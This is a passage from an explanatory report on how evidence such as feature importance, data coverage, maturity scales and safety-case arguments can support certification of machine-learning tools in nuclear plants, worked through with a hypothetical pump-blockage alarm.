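The weighted average is 57.5 per cent. Wang and colleagues also assumed that NAMAC's overall structure was adequate, and reported a 70 per cent belief that NAMAC can give correct recommendations. That figure implies weights of about 70 per cent for the digital twins and 30 per cent for the structure.

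Anyone can therefore check where the 70 per cent comes from. About 37 points of it come from the two assumptions. If only the rated evidence counted, with its weights scaled up to compensate, the result would be about 53 per cent.

Averaging also lets good evidence in one place make up for missing evidence in another. The twins learned from a simulation of EBR-II, an experimental sodium-cooled reactor. The researchers rated the validation of this simulation low, partly because nobody had compared its peak fuel temperatures with measurements and partly because the reactor tests did not cover all the accident conditions in which NAMAC might operate. With no validation evidence at all, the overall belief would have fallen only from 70 to 69 per cent. An assessor would be more likely to reject the whole claim, because even well-trained twins may give wrong advice if the temperatures they learned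 from are wrong.

A second calculation covers NAMAC in operation, and includes what the researchers call a data coverage assessment. This does not measure how much of the operational design domain the data fill. It is a detector of unfamiliar inputs, which estimates how uncertain a network is for lack of data and flags a reactor state when the uncertainty exceeds a threshold. When every check had passed, the belief in a correct recommendation was 79 per cent:

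0.9 × 0.9 × 1 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 1 ≈ 0.79

The two values of 0.9 are the researchers' confidence in the limits they set for departures from the prediction. They took these limits from an earlier demonstration and had not validated them. The first 1 assumes that working sensors are accurate, and the other three values come from tests of the detector. The result therefore depends almost entirely on the researchers' confidence in the limits. Changing each 0.9 to 0.99 would raise the belief to 96 per cent, and changing each to 0.8 would lower it to 63 per cent.

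The detector's 0.99 also depends on the mix of familiar and unfamiliar states in the test, because it is the share of the states passed by the detector that were familiar. Suppose a detector passes every familiar state and one in ten unfamiliar ones. If a tenth of the test states are unfamiliar, 99 per cent of those it passes are familiar. If half are unfamiliar, as might happen in an unusual accident, the figure drops to 91 per cent.

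The 70 and 79 per cent figures do not come from counting correct recommendations, so they cannot be compared with a target for probability of failure on demand. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the method involves subjective judgement, but argue that it at least makes the judgement visible. It does, since the sums above rely on the numbers they reported. Those numbers are most useful for finding weak evidence, which here concerns the validation of the simulation and the departure limits.

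### Maturity scales from the weapons laboratories

NAMAC's training data was rated low or medium on all four elements taken from the Predictive Capability Maturity Model, with geometry rated medium. Sandia National Laboratories published this scheme for judging computer simulations in 2007. Sandia works on nuclear weapons, and its engineers often have to rely on simulations because experiments are expensive or impossible.

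The original scheme has six elements: geometry, physics, checks on the code, checks on the numerical solution, validation against experiments, and uncertainty quantification. Each receives a level from 0 to 3. Level 0 suits early exploration, level 1 supports design, level 2 supports qualification, and level 3 is for decisions, such as certification, that rest on the simulation. For uncertainty quantification, a level 0 assessment relies on judgement alone, while level 3 requires a comprehensive analysis with no significant assumptions and an independent review.

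*Evaluating a Credibility Technical Basis Towards Trusted AI for High Consequence Applications* (Acquesta, 2024) adapts the elements to machine learning. Data representation replaces geometry, because a model can be no more credible than its training data. Knowledge of the subject replaces physics, and explainability becomes a separate element. Validation and uncertainty quantification remain.

This scheme would help an assessor in two ways. It requires people to judge how mature the explanation method is, so a SHAP chart does not count as evidence until someone has shown that SHAP works for the purpose. It also separates credibility from trust. Acquesta warns that people may trust a model whose credibility nobody has established, which is the risk in the Idaho survey.

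The adaptation is unfinished. The presentation defines levels for uncertainty but not for explainability or data representation, so two assessors could disagree about whether the pump's feature-importance chart meets level 2. Acquesta considers the checks on code and solution among the hardest to define, because a machine-learning model does not start from equations that someone can verify. The worked example is an epidemic model in which a neural network corrects the equations. This can reduce the equations' errors but adds uncertainties, such as the choice of network and whether training reached a good solution.

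Sandia has also described a more practical use of feature importance, in a project on monitoring the weapons stockpile. Engineers record waveforms from devices without damaging them, and a model classifies each device's condition. Sandia's *Credibility in Scientific Machine Learning* (2021) reports that the team wanted to identify the features that best separate the classes and use them to assess the quality of the training data. *AI for Security* (Oldfield, 2022) describes the task as classifying the ageing of devices and adds that the features may be in the time or frequency domain.

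The strength of a signal at a particular frequency is more likely to have a physical meaning than a single reading, as with the pump's vibration signal, so feature importance could expose a fault in the data. For example, if the strongest sign of age was a frequency produced by the test equipment, the laboratory might have measured the older devices on a different bench.

The team also planned to separate the model's uncertainty into a part caused by measurement noise, which more data of the same kind cannot reduce, and a part caused by a lack of examples, which shrinks as engineers collect more. This distinction would help them decide whether another test was worth running. Oldfield lists very small data sets, many sources of variation and a lack of physical models among the difficulties of detecting aged and counterfeit parts. Both accounts describe the plan, but neither gives an error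 rate or reports that anyone accepted a device based on the model.

### Measuring what users understand

A newer scale focuses on the people who use AI. *The Trust Calibration Maturity Model for Characterizing and Communicating Trustworthiness* (Steinmetz, Naugle and colleagues, 2025) rates a system from 1 to 4 on five dimensions: how well people know its performance; bias and robustness; transparency; safety and security; and usability. The scale is meant to help users trust a system as much as it deserves and no more. The table gives the levels for transparency.

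| Level | What users can understand | What is known about the mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | How inputs lead to outputs is unknown, and surprises are common | Nobody can inspect it |
| 2 | They have a rough idea of how an output arose | People have examined it case by case |
| 3 | They have an approximate but faithful idea, with some surprises | Developers have examined it systematically and told users the results |
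| 4 | They have an accurate idea and can rarely not explain a result after investigation | Developers know the reasons for outputs and tell users |

A system must meet every criterion for a level to receive it. The researchers rated ChatGPT, running GPT-4, on answering nuclear science questions and gave it level 1 for transparency. It can explain its answers if asked, but users cannot inspect its weights. An older-style chart of reasons would not have raised the score. Level 4 also requires tests with real users, so developers cannot claim it just because they find their own explanation clear.

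The second example, PhaseNet, picks out earthquake signals in Italian data. It got level 3 for performance, level 2 for transparency and level 1 for everything else. Its recall, the share of real signals it finds, was 0.80 ± 0.05. It can miss one signal in five and still get level 3 for performance because the scale measures how well people know the performance, not how good it is.

A pump alarm that misses 12 per cent of blockages could likewise get a high rating if its developers measured that rate carefully. The rating is a reasonable way to inform users, who can allow for a known weakness. But it does not show that the alarm is reliable enough, so a regulator would still have to compare the miss rate with the target.

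### The trial review

Sandia used this scale in the exercise that came closest to a regulatory review. *What Would Review of an AI Application Look Like?* (Vilim, Munson and Dennis, 2025) reports that Argonne National Laboratory wrote a mock submission, Sandia assessed it and NRC staff took part. The purpose was to work out how a review should proceed, not to decide whether to license the tool.

The submission concerned a system that purifies liquid sodium, the coolant in some advanced reactors, at an Argonne test facility. One of its main components, a cold trap, cools the sodium until impurities settle out. The diagnostic tool, PRO-AID, first calibrates a physics-based model of the system against training data and calculates the uncertainty in the model and the sensors. It then looks for differences between the model and the measurements. Finally, it combines these differences with the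 starting probability of each fault to rank the possible faults, including sensor faults.

The starting probabilities can decide which fault the tool ranks first. Suppose the pump's measured flow is lower than the physics predicts, and a blockage and a faulty flow sensor would explain this equally well. If sensor faults are twice as common as blockages, the tool gives a 67 per cent chance of a sensor fault and a 33 per cent chance of a blockage. If blockages are twice as common, the figures swap. Even if the equations are readable, the assessor still has to ask where the starting probabilities came from.

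The assessment had two steps. Sandia used the maturity levels to judge whether the safety report was ready for review, much as a clerk checks that a form is complete. It then examined the system's safety and asked for more information. The 12 themes in these requests fall into three groups:

- Method: how the developers divided the data for training, tuning and testing, how the tool performed on the test data, and how they verified the physics.
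- Behaviour: how accuracy varies with each input, and what happens when a faulty sensor is removed.
- Use in the plant: what performance is good enough, whether the stated uncertainty is right, how to set the detection threshold and starting probabilities, how the tool decides that a sensor is faulty, when to recalibrate it, and how it fits maintenance procedures.

None of the themes is a request for a feature-importance chart, possibly because the tool rests on physical equations. But the two questions about behaviour are requests for direct tests that would be useful for any model. For example, plotting the pump alarm's miss rate against inlet temperature would show that the alarm is less reliable in cold water.

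The presentation is less clear about explanation. It summarises transparency with the question "Is the model correct?", but the maturity levels rate how well users understand the model, and users can understand a model well even when it is wrong. For example, an engineer who understands the pump model's temperature curve can see from it that the model is wrong.

More than half of the themes concern use in the plant, and Vilim and colleagues conclude that developers should think about deployment during the research. They also note that the most accurate model may not give the safest system. They leave to future work the essential task of working out how accurate the tool must be, based on how it affects the system's safety. Without that figure, an assessor can tell whether the submission is thorough but not whether the tool is accurate enough.

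The team expected to publish its report in early 2026. Dennis planned an NRC research letter, based on the exercise, that would give staff options for evaluating other uses. The NRC symposium in March 2026 included a session on the draft. The NRC's page on its external work, updated in November 2026, does not mention a finished version.

### Demonstrations and approvals

The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency brought together regulators, plant operators and technologists to discuss a mock case for an AI system that detects unusual readings in a running plant. They considered explainability valuable for every use but insufficient by itself where the safety consequences are greater, according to Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026).

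The group was especially cautious about using AI to justify running a plant closer to its limits. For this use, participants wanted several different barriers against failure. For example, a physics model or a fixed rule could check the AI's output, or the AI could supplement a conventional analysis. For the pump line, this would mean keeping the low-flow trip even if the alarm's explanations were excellent.

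The participants also asked for independent checks on the data, records that let an auditor trace where the data came from, and tight limits to stop an AI system from operating outside the conditions covered by its training data. They recognised that technical justification remains difficult, and recommended setting up a group to write guidance on safe operating limits, explanations, uncertainty and validation.

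Inspection of plant components is another possible use. The NRC's September 2025 workshop included a talk from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory on evaluating automated analysis of inspection data. A talk is further from approval than the Argonne exercise, which had a submission and an assessor.

The Salem models, NAMAC, the sodium tool and the reactor language-model study described earlier are all demonstrations. The Salem work comes closest to everyday use, but its purpose is maintenance. NAMAC could affect the reactor directly, but the researchers assessed a simplified design using simulated data. The sodium tool had independent assessors, but they were testing the review process and were not deciding whether to grant a licence.

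As of November 2026, the NRC's page describes research, workshops and international papers on AI, and mentions no safety function approved on the basis of explanations or data coverage. An approval could exist without appearing there, because the page is not a register of licensing decisions. But an operator wanting to install the pump alarm as a safety function could not cite any of these published cases as a precedent.

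## How do these kinds of evidence fit into a safety case?

The NAMAC researchers averaged their evidence, so good training records partly made up for missing validation. A safety case is stricter, because if its argument depends on a claim that has no support, strong evidence for other claims cannot make up for the gap.

### The York method

Researchers at the University of York developed AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) to build such an argument for one machine-learning component. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes its six stages. Developers first define the component's role and the safety requirements it inherits from the wider system, then turn those requirements into ones they can test a model against. The other four stages cover data, training, verification and deployment.

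Each stage has an argument pattern, a reusable diagram with blanks for the developers to fill in. The diagram links a claim to the smaller claims or evidence that support it, and records the context and assumptions. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies the whole process to a car's pedestrian emergency braking system and reports that the process produces 34 items of safety evidence.

Paterson and colleagues give the example of a car that must obey stop signs. Its detector must find a sign in 95 per cent of the video frames taken within 80 metres of it, report a non-existent sign in fewer than 1 per cent of frames, and place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position. The developers then express all three requirements as one score, which must be at least 0.90. A model could reach 0.90 and still fail one of the requirements, so the developers must also show that meeting the score guarantees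 all three. The pump's assessor should check for the same problem if the developers report overall accuracy but the requirement is about missed blockages.

Under AMLAS, the developers do not see the final verification data, which may contain more hard cases than normal operation would, such as obscured signs in fog. This is a good way to find faults, but the developers would have to reweight the results to estimate the failure rate in service, as with the extra cold-water blockages.

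### A pattern for interpretability

None of the six stages is devoted to explanation. Ward and Habli (2020), in *An Assurance Case Pattern for the Interpretability of Machine Learning*, supply a pattern for that part of the argument. Its top claim is that the model is sufficiently interpretable in its intended context, and it has three supporting claims:

- The method is right: it gives the kind of explanation needed and is faithful enough to the model.
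- The context is right: the explanation reaches the right people, at the right time and in the place where they work.
- The format is right: those people can understand it.

Ward and Habli give the example of a system that diagnoses eye disease with two neural networks. The first turns a scan into a map of the tissues, and the second turns the map into a diagnosis. Clinicians work in the same order, so they can inspect the map before they accept the diagnosis, even though nobody has explained how either network works internally. Ward and Habli regard this explanation as faithful by definition because it describes the system's real structure. It is faithful about how the networks are connected, but the second network might still base its diagnosis on a detail of the map that no clinician would use.

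A developer could satisfy the whole pattern with a model that fails too often, because being "sufficiently interpretable" does not make a model reliable. Ward and Habli intend the pattern as one part of a wider safety case, and developers have to state which safety claim the explanation supports.

### A short case for the pump alarm

Suppose the plant can tolerate damage to the pump in at most one blockage in 2,000, which is about once in 40 years at 50 blockages a year. The argument could rest on four claims:

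1. The alarm misses at most one blockage in 20.
2. Operators respond to every alarm in time.
3. The low-flow trip fails to protect the pump in at most one blockage in 100.
4. The trip is no more likely to fail when the alarm has missed a blockage than at other times.

If all four claims are true, the top claim must be true, because 1/20 × 1/100 is 1/2,000. Robin Bloomfield of City St George's, University of London, and John Rushby of SRI International recommend this kind of deductive step in *Assurance 2.0* (2020). It often requires more evidence, because developers have to state and support claims they might otherwise leave out. Here, they would be most likely to forget the fourth claim.

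The first claim rests on test results. Coverage supports the narrower claim that the tests were relevant because they included the conditions in the operational design domain. Feature importance supports the claim that the alarm relies on cues a blockage produces, such as falling flow. This gives the assessor some reason to expect the test results to hold when the seasons change, but it does not change the measured failure rate.

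*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) provides templates for "argument defeaters", which are reasons to doubt a step in the argument. The table gives a defeater for each kind of evidence. Agreeing on them before the tests would make it harder for developers to explain away a bad result.

| Evidence | Claim it can support | Assumption it needs | Finding that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
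| Feature importance | The alarm relies mainly on flow and vibration | The scores are faithful to the approved model | Changing only the water temperature silences the alarm |
| Readable curves | Each signal moves the score in the physically correct direction | The expected physics applies to this pump | A rig test shows the opposite effect |
| Formal proof | The alarm sounds throughout a stated range of readings | The verifier is correct and its arithmetic matches the plant computer's | The installed alarm stays silent for a reading in that range |
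| Data coverage | The tests included the listed conditions | The list contains every condition that matters | A blockage has a cause that nobody listed |
| Test results | The alarm misses at most one blockage in 20 | The tests are independent, correctly judged and typical of operation | Inspectors find more missed blockages than the claim allows |
| Trials of a detector of unfamiliar inputs | The system flags readings unlike the training data | New conditions resemble those used in the trials | An unfamiliar blockage passes without a flag |

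If the alarm is advisory, the pump's developers could instead use a comparative argument, which shows that a system is no worse than what it replaces. Lee and colleagues include such arguments in their classification. For example, the developers might show that the alarm finds more blockages than the present inspection rounds do. This is easier to test than an absolute limit, but nobody may ever have shown that the inspection rounds were good enough.

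### Evidence that fails together

Several favourable results seem more convincing than one only if each could have been wrong independently of the others. In AMLAS, one description of the operating environment shapes the requirements, the data and the runtime monitors, so an omission in it could affect all three. Paterson and colleagues acknowledge that researchers are still working out how to assure the description's completeness.

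Suppose the pump's engineers listed weed, ice and silt as causes of blockage but forgot jellyfish. The training data could then cover every listed condition, and the alarm could pass every test on a rig that reproduces only those three causes. The developers would also have tuned the detector of unfamiliar inputs on the same three causes, and the importance scores would come from records without jellyfish. All of this evidence would look good, but the alarm could still miss a blockage caused by a swarm of jellyfish.

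The effect on confidence can be large. Suppose coverage, testing and the detector trials each have a 10 per cent chance of missing a serious weakness. If they were independent, all three would miss it 0.1 per cent of the time. But if half of each 10 per cent comes from the same omission in the operational design domain, all three would miss it about 5 per cent of the time, or 50 times as often.

Keeping the verification data away from the developers doesn't solve this if both teams work from the same list of causes. Someone outside the project could help by drawing up a second list from incidents at other plants before seeing the first. Data from real blockages recorded after the developers stopped changing the model would also help, because it could include causes that neither list contains. The items of evidence can also share a faulty sensor or a labelling rule, so the assessor should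 trace each one back to its source.

### Designing the system so that the model has less to prove

Paterson and colleagues say AMLAS must be combined with guidance on the wider system. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) go further in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, arguing that assurance should focus on the safe use of AI instead of on "safe AI".

A conventional backup can greatly reduce the testing needed. With the low-flow trip, 59 failure-free tests would support the first claim at 95 per cent confidence, and the plant would have that many blockages in about 14 months. Without the trip, the alarm alone would have to meet the limit of one in 2,000, which would take 5,990 failure-free tests, or 120 years of blockages.

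The backup helps much less if it fails for the same reasons as the model. If the alarm and the trip read the same flow sensor, and that sensor fails in one blockage in 1,000, the chance of damage rises to about 0.0015, three times the limit. Separate sensors would not be enough if some blockages damage the pump before flow falls to the trip's setting. If such blockages make up 5 per cent of the total and the alarm misses one in 20 of them, the chance of damage is about 0.003.

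A runtime monitor watches the system and triggers a safe response when specified conditions no longer hold. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) describes one for a robot that would patrol a nuclear storage facility. A simple controller compares the radiation dose rate with two thresholds. The robot slows down if the dose rate exceeds the first, and stops and waits for retrieval if it exceeds the second. The controller ignores operators' commands in both states.

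They also propose monitors tied to the safety case. The software marks a claim for review if readings in service violate an assumption behind it, or if confidence in the claim falls below a set level such as 0.95. For the pump, one missed jellyfish blockage could reopen the claim about coverage.

A monitor of this kind fails if its sensor is wrong or if the response it triggers is unsafe. The robot stops where the dose rate is highest, and someone may have to go in and fetch it. Stopping a pump can also be dangerous if the pump is cooling equipment that is still hot.

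Engineers can also limit the model's authority. They might let the pump model start a spare pump but never stop the running one or delay the trip. A false alarm would then cause some wear and an inspection. But such limits give no protection when the model does nothing, as when it misses a blockage.

### When people are the safeguard

The second claim in the pump case is that operators respond to every alarm. If a chart leads them to dismiss one genuine alarm in 20, the first line of protection fails in almost 10 per cent of blockages instead of 5, and the chance of damage nearly doubles. For example, the chart might attribute most of the alarm to low flow, and the operators might blame the low flow on a valve they remember a colleague partly closing. They would then wrongly dismiss the alarm even though the explanation was faithful.

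An explanation can also create a hazard when the model's answer is correct. Paterson and colleagues report that using a prostate cancer support system revealed a hazard its designers had not foreseen. The system can classify a case correctly but mark too little on the tissue map, so a clinician who trusted the map could underestimate the extent of the disease.

Assessors, too, may mistake a fluent, coherent document for real understanding. Bloomfield (2026), in *Understanding*, warns of the illusion of explanatory depth, in which people believe they understand a complex system until someone asks them to explain it step by step. Bloomfield proposes that everyone involved in a decision write a statement of what they understand, which others can challenge. The pump's assessor could write down, before any test, what the alarm will do in cold water with flow at 70 per cent. A wrong prediction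 would show that the explanation was less informative than it seemed.

Human checks may also get weaker over time. *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector* (2025) warns that AI could erode the skills of operating and regulatory staff. An operator who has not diagnosed a blockage unaided for five years can't be relied on to catch one that the model misses. The plant could reduce this risk with regular unaided practice and an instrument the model doesn't use, such as a pressure gauge across the intake screen.

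### Should explanation be a path to certification?

Vinuesa and colleagues propose using explanations as evidence for certification, alongside performance tests. They would compare the explanations with known physics, check how stable they remain under unusual conditions, and treat inconsistent attributions as a sign of uncertainty. Their best argument is that tests cover only the conditions tried, while knowledge of the mechanism lets people anticipate failures under other conditions and trace the cause after an accident.

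An engineer who finds a crack in a beam can use fracture mechanics to calculate how much load the beam will still bear. Nobody has a comparable theory for calculating a model's miss rate from a pattern of attributions, which limits the comparison Vinuesa and colleagues draw with structural inspection. A model can also miss every early blockage and still have stable, physically plausible attributions. Vinuesa and colleagues themselves warn that explanations can be illusory and need rigorous validation, so at present their approach is more a research programme than a method an applicant could use.

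Bloomfield and Rushby also want understanding, but set a higher standard for it. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2025), they argue that testing alone is insufficient when very high confidence is required, and that people must thoroughly understand how critical components work and interact. Their earlier paper, *Models are Central to AI Assurance* (2024), explains that, from this perspective, nobody can assure that a machine-learning system builds an accurate picture of the world from its sensors. The best argument for their view is that it makes the safety case depend on parts that engineers already know how to justify, such as the low-flow trip.

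However, such a part must be able to recognise the danger. A simple switch can detect low flow, but a device that detects when a car has missed a stop sign would need to recognise stop signs itself. If no simpler check exists, the designers must either justify the model or not use it.

Others would keep uncertain components out of the highest-consequence functions altogether. The best argument for this is that the model's benefits cannot justify the risk if one failure could be catastrophic and nobody can show that it is rare enough. In *Ban the Use of AI in the Nuclear-Energy Permitting Process*, the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, similarly argues that even minute errors can compromise nuclear safety thresholds, citing Guerra and Khlaaf's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025). In the institute's *Atoms for Algorithms*, Heidy Khlaaf also objects to US Department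 of Energy plans that she says include eliminating human intervention.

The proposed ban covers generative AI used in licensing, where a model may invent facts in a long technical document. Evidence of that problem does not apply directly to a small model with four inputs and fixed weights. Excluding the pump alarm would also remove the plant's early warning and leave it relying on the trip alone. The case for exclusion is strongest for a function such as reactor shutdown, where simple sensors and logic already work and no practical amount of testing could show that a learned model meets the required failure probability.
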